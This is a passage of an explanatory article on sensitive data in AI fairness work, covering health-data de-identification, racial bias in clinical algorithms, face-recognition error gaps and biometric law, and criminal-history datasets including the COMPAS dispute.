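- phone and fax numbers, and email, web and IP addresses
- social security, medical record, insurance, account, licence, vehicle and device numbers
- any place smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code (the US postcode) if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover
- all dates except the year, and exact ages of 90 or over
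- any other unique number, characteristic or code

Under HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule, health data is no longer protected once an organisation has removed a list of identifiers and knows of no way to identify a patient from what is left. The list doesn't include race, sex, diagnosis or ages below 90. A hospital could therefore trim the dates and postcodes in its triage file, keep the race column and share the result, which HIPAA would no longer protect.

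Recording birth dates and ZIP codes less precisely makes people much harder to single out. The US health department's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) cites estimates that over half of US residents have a unique combination of birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code. With only birth year, sex and the first three ZIP digits, that share falls to about 0.04%. Neither estimate takes race or illness into account.

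### How one patient stands out

Suppose a three-digit ZIP area has 30,000 residents, of whom 90% are White, 1% are Native American and 1% are 67 years old. It would have about 135 White women aged 67, but only one or two Native American women of that age. If the local hospital's Safe Harbor file lists a 67-year-old Native American woman with a rare muscle disease, a neighbour who knows about her illness can find her row, and may learn from it that she also takes medicine for depression.

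One common measure of this risk is k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every row matches at least k − 1 others in the columns an outsider could use to identify someone. In the invented table below, which covers five women from the same area, those columns are age and race.

| Age | Race | Diagnosis | Age as released | Race as released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | Native American | Rare muscle disease | 60–69 | Removed |
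| 62 | White | Diabetes | 60–69 | Removed |
| 64 | White | Asthma | 60–69 | Removed |
| 71 | White | Asthma | 70–79 | Removed |
| 78 | Black | Diabetes | 70–79 | Removed |

With exact ages and races, every row is unique, so k is 1. In the released version, three women share one combination and two share the other. Since k is the size of the smallest group, the table is 2-anonymous.

This still doesn't stop the neighbour, who knows the diagnosis. The hospital would have to treat diagnosis as an identifying column too, and perhaps replace the disease with a broader term. K-anonymity also doesn't always hide the diagnosis. If both women in their seventies had diabetes, an outsider could learn that each of them had it without knowing which row was whose. HHS doesn't require a particular value of k.

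Protecting patients from being identified also makes it harder to compare groups. If a table includes only one Native American woman, wider age bands can't hide her, so the hospital has to remove her race or her row. In an example in the guidance, an expert finds only one 25-year-old man from a certain region in a dataset, can't tell how many others live there, and recommends deleting his record. If an expert does this throughout a file, the smallest groups lose the largest share of their records.

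HIPAA also allows hospitals to share a partly de-identified file, called a limited data set. The hospital removes names and most other direct identifiers but can keep full dates, ZIP codes and race. It may share the file only for research, public health or health care operations. The recipient must sign an agreement not to identify anyone, and patients' privacy depends on the recipient keeping that agreement.

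### Who is missing from medical datasets

Dermatologists often classify skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). Many free collections of skin images consist largely of types I to III, according to *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*. *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis* reports that darker skin is substantially under-represented and that nearly all recent studies of AI in dermatology still use the same main public datasets.

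Photographs of psoriasis on the web rarely show dark skin. *Representation of Psoriasis on the Web for Patients With Skin of Color* classified 2,341 photographs from five sites and found that 5.2% showed dark skin. On DermNet, a medical reference site, the share was 3.2%.

Including more patients with dark skin is not enough if studies don't report how well the software works for them. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* describes a review in which only 1 of 114 studies gave results for all skin types. Another review found 22 studies whose training images included at least 10% skin of colour, and none of them gave results by skin type.

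Demographic reporting for approved machine-learning medical devices has improved but is still poor. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, read the public summaries of all 168 such devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. The race or ethnicity of the people in the data appeared in 26 summaries (15.5%), and their sex in 73 (43.5%). An earlier review of 692 devices authorised from 1995 to 2023 found race or ethnicity reported for only 3.6%. The FDA's registry listed 1,430 devices in March 2026, by Youn's count, so several hundred are not in either review.

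When a device's summary leaves out race, a hospital buying the device can't tell whether the developer tested it only on White patients. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 31 devices whose summaries reported demographics, and in 13 of them fewer than a fifth of participants came from racial or ethnic minorities. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* found that only 77 of 545 published studies testing commercial AI for radiology gave both the number of patients in a demographic group and the results for that group. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no product approved in Japan that had results reported by age, sex or ethnicity.

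Missing groups can also distort what counts as normal. Researchers build reference charts of brain structure, much like children's growth charts, and may read a large deviation as a sign of illness. In *To which reference class do you belong?*, Rutherford, Wolfers and colleagues (2024) tested widely used charts on people whose race they knew. They couldn't determine the racial makeup of the original reference group because many of the studies behind it had not collected or shared race. Deviation scores differed between racial groups, so a patient's unusual score might reflect the makeup of the reference group rather than a disease. Adding race as an input to new charts built from mostly White samples didn't easily remove the differences.

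### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Many US hospitals offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. Because this help is expensive, they use software to choose who gets it. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the largest of these tools, using an academic hospital's records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital's race data came from patients' own answers.

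The algorithm worked in three steps:

1. It took a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs. The manufacturer had deliberately left out race.
2. It predicted the patient's total medical costs for the next year, which the hospital used as a measure of need.
3. It ranked patients by predicted cost. The hospital's system automatically marked those above the 97th percentile for the programme, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for a decision.

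The researchers compared Black and White patients who had the same score.

| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the next year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the next year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score predicted cost about equally accurately for both groups, but it did not measure illness equally accurately. Black patients at the cutoff for automatic selection were considerably sicker, and their blood pressure and diabetes were worse at a given score.

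The gap arose because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients who were just as ill. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year on average. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as trouble getting to appointments, distrust of doctors, and doctors' biases. This is label bias, in which the recorded outcome, here cost, is a worse measure for one group than for another.

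To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models, again without race as an input, that differed only in what they predicted. The Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% for the model that predicted total cost, 21.0% for avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% for active chronic conditions. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share, but it remained far below the simulated 46.5%.

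Doctors' judgement corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. This version reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, and still didn't use race as an input.

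The algorithm was unfair even though it did not use race, and researchers could find the fault because the hospital had recorded patients' race. They also needed diagnoses and laboratory results, which are some of the most private data in the file, because an auditor with only race and cost data would have judged the algorithm fair.

### Race as an input in kidney and lung formulas

Doctors have revised some medical formulas that used race as an input. One such formula estimates kidney function from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. A version that many laboratories adopted after 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. In the studies behind it, Black participants had higher creatinine levels on average than other participants with the same measured kidney function. Doctors often attributed this difference to greater muscle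 mass, but the evidence was weak.

Suppose two patients have the same age, sex and creatinine, and the formula gives 18 for both before any adjustment. The White patient's result stays at 18, but the Black patient's becomes 20.9. In the US, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant at 20 or below, so the Black patient has to get sicker first. The patient in the earlier example, whose father is a Black Dominican and whose mother's family came from Lebanon, could qualify or not depending on which box a receptionist ticked.

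In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended estimating kidney function with a new formula that does not use race. The old formula overestimated Black patients' kidney function by a median of 3.7 units and other patients' by 0.5. The new one underestimates Black patients' function by 3.6 units and overestimates other patients' by 3.9. Black patients now tend to get specialist care and a place on the transplant waiting list sooner, but some may get a diagnosis or a reduced drug dose that they don't need.

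In 2022 the US transplant network banned the race adjustment in estimates of kidney function. From January 2023 it also required hospitals to identify Black patients whose waiting time had started late because of the adjustment and credit them for the lost time. By March 2024 more than 14,000 patients, whom hospitals could identify only because their records included race, had gained an average of about two years.

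In a lung test, a patient breathes out hard into a machine, and the doctor compares the volume with what is normal for someone of that age, sex and height. Many machines also adjust for race, setting the normal volume for Black patients 10% to 15% lower than for White patients. If the normal volume is 4.0 litres for a White patient and 3.4 for a Black patient, and both breathe out 2.9, the White patient scores 73% of normal and the Black patient 85%. Doctors have often treated anything below 80% as a sign of disease, so they might investigate only the White patient.

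In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended using one standard for everyone, which lies between the old ones. If the new standard were 3.7 litres in this example, both patients would score 78%. Researchers estimated in 2024 that the change could raise disability payments to Black veterans by more than $1 billion a year and cut payments to White veterans by about half a billion. A lower score can also do harm, such as keeping a Black applicant out of firefighting or making a surgeon less willing to operate.

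### When race belongs in a clinical model

Few researchers now want either to ban race from all clinical models or to include it by default. Rutherford and colleagues trace race adjustments to the practice of treating White men's bodies as the norm, but describe a consensus that doctors should judge each use of race by the reasons for it. They also cite studies in which ignoring demographic information made predictions less accurate or less equal between groups.

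In *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health*, Were, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that developers include race only when it can make a model fairer and they understand what it stands for in the data. They say developers should not use race as a substitute for genetic ancestry, and should ask whether facts such as income, education or neighbourhood could replace it. In one study they describe, adding such facts improved predictions of which Black patients would die in hospital.

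This is a sensible default, but it can be difficult to apply. Replacing race with income and neighbourhood means collecting more sensitive facts about each patient, and someone may be able to infer race from those facts anyway, as software can from X-rays. If a model includes race, clinics need to record it the way the original researchers did, and Venkataramani and colleagues point out that clinics often don't. A model trained on patients' own answers could give the wrong risk for someone whose race a clerk has guessed.

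### The STANDING Together recommendations

Developers can apply such tests only if they know what is in a dataset and how people recorded it. The STANDING Together project, reported by Alderman and colleagues, has produced 29 recommendations for this purpose, 18 for people who create health datasets and 11 for people who use them. The project consulted 194 people in 25 countries on draft items, and a final meeting of 26 people kept only the items that at least 70% voted to include. The recommendations are voluntary, although a regulator or funder could require them.

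Several go further than the general datasheet. Creators should:

- name the groups missing from the dataset, and explain why they are missing if the reason is known
- state how they recorded attributes such as race, with self-report preferred, and whether they later merged or changed any categories
- report how many answers are "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say", and if possible why
- describe what patients were told would happen to their data
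- point out groups at risk of worse health for social reasons

A dataset that followed these recommendations would give a buyer much of the information that most FDA summaries omit. Under the recommendations, creators should also include relevant attributes for each person unless doing so could identify or endanger them, in which case they should give totals. The Native American woman in the invented table would therefore appear only in a total, which can't show whether a model was right about her.

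## Biometric data

US hospitals that share a file under HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule must remove full-face photographs as well as fingerprints, because either can identify a patient without a name. Under EU law, a fingerprint scan made to identify someone is biometric data, but an ordinary photograph of a face usually isn't.

### What counts as biometric data

The GDPR's definition, which the UK data protection regulator quotes in ICO's *Biometrics insight report*, breaks down into four tests, according to PANELFIT's *Biometric data*. Data are biometric only if they:

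- are personal data
- result from "specific technical processing"
- relate to someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, fingerprints or way of walking
- make it possible to identify that person uniquely, or to confirm who they are

A photograph on a hospital badge is not in itself biometric data. *Biometric recognition*, guidance from the regulator, the ICO, explains that a picture can show someone's physical characteristics without being biometric data, and may become biometric only after further technical steps. If the hospital runs the badge photographs through software so that staff can open doors with their faces, the software's output is biometric data.

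The Article 9 ban on using special category data is narrower than this definition, because it covers biometric data only when someone uses them to identify a person. For example, a shop's camera might measure customers' faces to estimate their ages. If the measurements couldn't single anyone out, they aren't biometric data. If they could, but the shop never uses them that way, they are biometric data that the ban doesn't cover.

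The EU's 2024 AI Act defines biometric data without the GDPR's test about identifying someone. Its definition includes facial expressions, keystroke patterns and body postures, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 28*. The shop's age estimates could therefore involve biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR. This is less clear because, according to the Act's preamble, its definition should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's, though the preamble adds that biometric data can also be used to sort people into categories (ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 14 Biometric data* reproduces the text).

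### How a face becomes a template

Face recognition software doesn't compare photographs directly. It works roughly like this:

1. The software finds the face in a photograph, then turns and resizes it so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions.
2. A model converts the face into a list of numbers, often several hundred of them. Developers train the model so that two photographs of one person produce similar lists.
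3. The system stores the list, which engineers call a template, with the person's name or number. This step is enrolment.
4. When a new photograph arrives, the software makes a template from that too, and calculates how similar the two templates are.
5. If the similarity score reaches a threshold, the system reports a match.

In a simplified example with templates of three numbers, Ana's enrolled template is (0.8, 0.6, 0). A new photograph of her gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a photograph of a stranger gives (0, 0.6, 0.8). One common way to score a match is to multiply the numbers position by position and add the results. Ana's new photograph scores 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96, and the stranger's scores 0 + 0.36 + 0 = 0.36. With a threshold of 0.9, only Ana's new photograph matches.

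The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software from many developers. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) notes that each developer uses its own scale for scores, and warns against reading them as probabilities. A score of 0.96, for example, doesn't mean a 96% chance that two photographs show the same person. Raising the score required for a match reduces false positives, where the system matches two different people, but causes more false negatives, where it fails to match two photographs of one person.

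False positives become more likely when a system searches a whole database. If photographs of two different people match 3 times in 100,000, a search through 1,000 strangers has about a 3% chance of at least one false match. If the error rate within a group is ten times higher, searching for one member among 1,000 others from that group has about a 26% chance. These calculations assume the software makes each comparison separately, which some search software doesn't.

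People cannot change their faces after a leak as they would a password. A company can replace its templates by switching to software that produces different numbers, or by scrambling each template with a replaceable secret key. Either method helps against a thief who has only the old numbers. But researchers have reconstructed recognisable faces from templates, and a thief who has the face can make a new template with whatever software the company switches to.

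### Gender Shades

The best-known study of unequal errors in face analysis is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. It tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, which is a different task from identifying the person. In the two existing face datasets they examined, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people were lighter-skinned, so they built their own from 1,270 official portraits of members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person a type on the Fitzpatrick skin scale, and the researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They used the portraits to test three companies' services.

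| Share of people whose gender the software got wrong | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The darker-skinned people came mostly from African parliaments and the lighter-skinned people mostly from Nordic parliaments, so differences between the countries' photographs could have caused some of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking only at South Africa, whose parliament has members of many skin types, and saw the same pattern.

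All three companies released new versions. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM.

### Who gets wrongly matched

Official tests of face recognition itself show that large gaps between groups remain. In 2019 NIST found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often differed by a factor of less than 3. NIST's December 2025 explanation gives examples that compare other groups with East European women. False positive rates are about 200 times as high for East Asian women and about 19 times as high for West African women, and at the low end of the range they are at most three times as high.

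Part of the 200-fold gap arises because the test database contains 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women. Each woman in a larger group has more people she could be confused with, but this would account for a factor of only three or four. Group size can't explain the West African figure, since the database contains only 10,675 West African women. NIST has no ethnicity data for these photographs, so it uses country of birth as a proxy, choosing countries with little recent migration from other continents.

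The two kinds of error have different causes, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. False negatives depend heavily on picture quality, and can occur when a camera underexposes dark skin, for example. False positives happen even with perfect pictures, so better lighting won't fix them. They arise partly because the training data may have included too few people from a group for the model to learn to tell them apart. In September 2026, Singal reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that NIST's latest tests of one-to-one matching still showed gaps between demographic groups.

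The most detailed recent figures on facial recognition come from Britain, where police search a national database of 19 million custody photographs about 25,000 times a month. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, who stated their own ethnicity. They searched for each volunteer among about 180,000 custody photographs, once with the volunteer's picture in the set and once without.

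| Volunteers | Threshold 0.8: wrongly matched to someone else | Threshold 0.9: correctly found |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| Everyone | 2.7% | 91.9% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches in any group, but it missed more people, Black people most often. The estimates for small groups are rough. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and the standard error on their 9.9% figure is 2.6 percentage points.

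A false match puts at risk the lookalike in the database, whom police may investigate, rather than the person in the search photograph. The laboratory calculated who would be falsely matched at a lower threshold of 0.7 if the searches followed the ethnic and gender mix of people the police arrest. Black women make up about 1% of those arrested but would be 9% of the top-ranked false matches. Asian men make up 7% of those arrested but would be 27% of these matches.

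The Home Office (the UK interior ministry) reports in its *Summary* (2025) that the facial recognition software found the right person over 99% of the time at the setting police used. Reaching that rate in the laboratory's test requires a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the gaps between groups appear. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that forces successfully lobbied to keep using the biased system because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

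The Home Office says a trained operator and an investigator must check every match, but that safeguard doesn't always work. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead, and that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests after false matches by March 2026. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was visibly not pregnant.

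The Home Office has bought a replacement that it says can run without significant differences between groups. In a later test with the same volunteers, a different system, used for scanning crowds, showed no statistically significant differences between groups at two of three thresholds, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*. But a test with 401 volunteers could miss a modest gap.

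### IBM's Diversity in Faces

If models fail on groups that are rare in their training data, the obvious fix is to collect more faces. IBM tried this in January 2019, less than a year after *Gender Shades*, with its Diversity in Faces dataset. It covered about a million photographs, which IBM picked from a public collection of some 100 million images and videos posted on the photo-sharing site Flickr under licences allowing reuse.

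IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset described each face with ten sets of measurements and didn't label race. The measurements included distances and ratios between features, symmetry, skin colour, and age and gender as guessed by software and by paid workers. Researchers could use them to check whether a collection of faces varied enough on each measure.

In March 2019 the journalist Olivia Solon reported for NBC News that IBM had used pictures from Flickr without the knowledge of the photographers or the people in them. The photographer grants the Flickr licence but can't consent for the person in the picture. IBM offered to remove pictures on request, but the request had to include links to them, and IBM hadn't published a list of the pictures it had used.

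Two Illinois residents, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, sued IBM in 2020 and then companies that had obtained the dataset, including Amazon and Microsoft. A federal judge in Chicago let most of the claims against IBM go ahead. In 2022 another judge ruled for Amazon and Microsoft because the Illinois law the plaintiffs had sued under didn't apply to what the companies had done outside the state.

### The Illinois biometric law

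The Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans, and scans of "hand or face geometry". Before collecting this data, a private company must tell the person in writing why it wants the data and how long it will keep it, and get their written agreement. The company may not sell the data and must publish a schedule for destroying it. The act explicitly excludes photographs and demographic data, so it doesn't cover a race column in a dataset. When IBM was sued under the act, it argued that it had only used photographs. The plaintiffs replied that measuring the distances in a face is a scan of its geometry.

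Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, people can sue for $1,000 for each careless violation and $5,000 for each reckless or deliberate one. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that they don't have to show any harm beyond the violation itself. In 2023 it ruled that every scan counted as a separate violation. A worker who clocked in and out with a fingerprint 250 days a year for five years could then claim for 2,500 scans, or $2.5 million at the lower rate. The fast-food chain White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion.

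Illinois amended its Biometric Information Privacy Act in August 2024. A person whose fingerprint a company collects repeatedly by the same method can now recover damages only once, and an electronic signature counts as written consent. Federal trial judges at first disagreed about whether the amendment applied to lawsuits already filed.

| Company | What people sued over | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
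| Facebook | Suggesting names for faces in photographs | $650 million (2021) |
| Google | Grouping photographs by face | $100 million (2022) |
| TikTok | Face data, among other privacy claims | $92 million (2022) |
| BNSF, a railway | Truck drivers' fingerprints | $75 million (2024) |
| Clearview AI | A face search engine built from web photographs | A 23% stake in the company (2025) |

The law makes no exception for research that aims to reduce bias, and IBM could hardly have collected a million signatures from strangers on Flickr. But without such a law, most of the people pictured would have had little chance to object. The law also makes whoever wants the data responsible for asking, which seems fairer than expecting people to search a dataset for their own faces.

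### Datasets built on consent

Some companies have built face datasets by asking people to take part. Meta released one in 2021 with videos of 3,011 paid participants. The most ambitious so far is Sony AI's FHIBE, which *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes in detail.

| | Diversity in Faces | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|
| Images | About 1 million | 10,318, of 1,981 people |
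| Source | Flickr | Paid participants, at or above their country's minimum wage |
| Agreement of those pictured | None | Signed consent form |
| Age | Guesses by software and by workers | Participants' own answers |
| Ancestry | Not recorded | Participants' own answers |

Sony spent about $308,500 on collecting the images and about $450,000 on fixed costs such as legal advice and quality checks, not counting the work of 25 staff. Collection cost about $30 an image, so collecting a million at that rate would cost about $30 million. According to the team's blog post, *FHIBE*, the project took more than three years.

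Participants can withdraw at any time. Sony then publishes a new version of the dataset without their pictures and emails everyone who downloaded the old one, telling them to delete it. Withdrawal doesn't affect software already developed with the data, as participants learned before they signed. Some of the more sensitive information, such as disability and pregnancy, appears only as totals.

For FHIBE, Sony aimed for equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but ended up with too few older people. Even equal groups would have had about 40 people each, or 780 different pairs, far too few to measure a false match rate of 3 in 100,000. FHIBE can be used to test whether software fails to find some people's faces, but it is too small to show who gets wrongly matched.

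The terms of the best consent-based dataset bar users from training models on its images, except to detect or reduce bias, and from using the images to evaluate law enforcement software. The second restriction protects participants who don't want to help the police, but it also prevents anyone from using the dataset to check systems whose mistakes can lead to an arrest.

Sony also excluded residents of Illinois, Texas, Washington and California. The datasheet doesn't explain why, but the first three have laws specifically about biometric data.

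### The EU ban on inferring race from faces

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act bans certain uses of biometric data to infer sensitive traits. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists five conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply: someone sells, deploys or uses an AI system; it is a biometric categorisation system; it sorts people individually; it does so from their biometric data; and it infers a sensitive trait. The traits are race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation. Under this test, inferring someone's race from their voice is illegal, but the ban doesn't cover estimating age from a face because age is not a listed trait.

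The EU AI Act's ban on using biometric data to infer attributes such as race, which has applied since February 2025, does not cover the "labelling or filtering" of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) gives one reason for such labelling as ensuring that a dataset represents all demographic groups equally.

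A shop chain could find out in several ways whether its security cameras fail to detect Black customers' faces more often than White customers' faces.

| How the shop learns people's race | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Volunteers state their race and walk past the camera | No, since no software infers anything |
| Paid workers label stored pictures | No, since people make the guesses |
| Software labels a lawfully acquired set of stored pictures | Probably not, because of the exception for labelling |
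| The camera labels each customer on arrival, and the shop keeps only the totals | Probably yes |

The last two rows could involve the same software and the same customers. If the shop records for an hour and labels the recording afterwards, it seems to be labelling a dataset, but if it labels people as they come in, it is sorting them. The delay matters because a guard can act on a live label while the customer is still in the shop, and the ban has no exception for a company that promises not to act on the labels. However, the legally safer method may be worse for privacy, because it leaves the shop with stored faces labelled by race, whereas the live system keeps only totals.

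A lot depends on what "lawfully acquired" means. Customers whom the shop filmed to prevent theft didn't agree to racial labelling, and because the labels would reveal racial origin, the shop would also need an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. The same doubt applies to any set of web photographs like IBM's. Even with a clear purpose, a company needs the right to use the pictures.

The shop might label skin tone, which isn't on the AI Act's list, instead of race. Skin tone would also be the better label for this audit, since underexposure of dark skin is a known cause of missed faces. But a court might still treat skin tone as race, given how broadly the CJEU has read the GDPR. Skin tone also would not be a suitable label for an audit of false matches. In the British test at a threshold of 0.8, the software wrongly matched 5.3% of Asian men and 0.4% of Black men, a difference no one would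 predict from the darkness of their skin.

Volunteers avoid most of these problems, and the British laboratory found large gaps with only 401 of them. But volunteers tend to look towards the camera, and they aren't usually filmed in poor light or in the rain with their hoods up.

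## Criminal-history data

Prosecutors dropped the case against Porcha Woodruff, the pregnant woman whom police arrested after a false face match. A dataset of arrests would still include her, but a dataset of convictions would not. Criminal-history data can come from four stages of a case:

- Arrest: police detain someone they suspect of a crime.
- Charge: a prosecutor, or in some places the police, formally accuses the person.
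- Conviction: the person pleads guilty or a court finds them guilty.
- Sentence: the court sets a punishment, such as a fine, probation or prison.

Some people who are arrested are never convicted, for example because police release them or a jury acquits them. Only a conviction records a finding that the person committed the crime, and courts sometimes convict innocent people.

Datasets tend to record arrests and charges more reliably than outcomes, because staff enter arrests and charges at the start of a case, while the verdict may come a year later and be filed by another agency. *A Survey and Datasheet Repository of Publicly Available US Criminal Justice Datasets*, by Zilka, Butcher and Weller, describes 15 datasets, most of which cover only some stages of a case. For example, police datasets list reported crimes and arrests, while a survey of prison inmates covers only people already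 serving time.

### What an arrest record measures

Police can arrest people only for crimes they know about. Suppose two people each buy illegal drugs ten times. One lives where police patrol heavily and one purchase in ten leads to an arrest. The other lives where one purchase in fifty does. If the risk of arrest is independent for each purchase, the first person has a 65% chance of at least one arrest and the second has an 18% chance.

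Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, looked for this effect in Oakland, California, by comparing police drug-crime records with an estimate of where drug users lived. They based the estimate on a national health survey about drug use and an artificial population that matched the city's census data. The police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. Estimated drug use was spread much more evenly and varied mainly with how many people lived in each place.

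Lum and Isaac then tested what would happen if police used these records to decide where to patrol. They ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime-forecasting software, for every day of 2011. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. It would have sent police to Black residents' neighbourhoods at about twice the rate of white residents', though the two groups' estimated drug use was about equal.

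Finally, they simulated a feedback loop. Whenever the algorithm sent police somewhere, the simulation added 20% to the crimes recorded there, on the assumption that officers find more crime where they patrol more. With those extra records as input, the algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in the places it had already targeted.

Critics pointed out that PredPol didn't forecast drug crime and objected that people don't always take drugs at home. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that about 65% of the incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. She had chosen drug crime because health surveys measure drug use without relying on the police. The feedback loop doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use being right.

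The objection about the type of crime is still partly valid. Police find drug possession mostly by looking for it, whereas victims report burglaries, so burglary records probably depend less on patrols. The 20% was also an assumption, so the simulation shows how a loop could arise but not how strong it is in any real city. Independent tests of such software are rare because the companies haven't released their raw data, according to The Markup (2021), a news site that investigates technology.

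Researchers sometimes use arrests for violent crime to avoid the problem, since the racial mix of people arrested roughly matches the mix that victims describe. But *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) found that the chance of arrest after a violent crime also varies with the offender's race. The size and direction of the gap depended on the kind of crime, so no single correction would fix the records.

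### How ProPublica built the COMPAS data

The COMPAS dataset is named after the software that scored the defendants in it for their risk of reoffending. Northpointe, now Equivant, developed the software. It draws on more than 130 questions, some of which staff answer from official files. None of the questions asks about race, but one asks whether there is much crime in the person's neighbourhood.

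The news organisation ProPublica built the dataset to check the scores. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the steps:

1. ProPublica asked the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, for the scores of everyone assessed in 2013 and 2014, and received 18,610 people's. It kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial.
2. It downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, running to April 1, 2016, and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a check of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.
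3. It took each person's race from the sheriff's records.
4. It counted someone as a reoffender if they were arrested and booked into jail for a new offence within two years. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date didn't count.

The outcome is therefore a new arrest, which may not have led to a conviction. The main file for two-year outcomes covers 7,214 people.

### The dispute over the scores

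COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the developer labels 1 to 4 as low risk. ProPublica treated any higher score as a prediction of reoffending. The table uses ProPublica's counts and shows them as percentages of each group.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate (no new arrest, but a medium or high score) | 45% | 23% |
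| False negative rate (new arrest, but a low score) | 28% | 48% |
| Share of people with a medium or high score who had a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded in 2016 that the COMPAS risk-assessment software was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who were not charged with new crimes were almost twice as likely to have received a medium or high score as white defendants who were not charged with new crimes. When only scores of 8 to 10 counted as high, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get a false high rating.

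Northpointe defended the scores with the figures in the last row. A judge wants to know what a score implies, and a medium or high score implied about the same chance of a new arrest for both groups. If anything, such a score slightly understated the risk for Black defendants.

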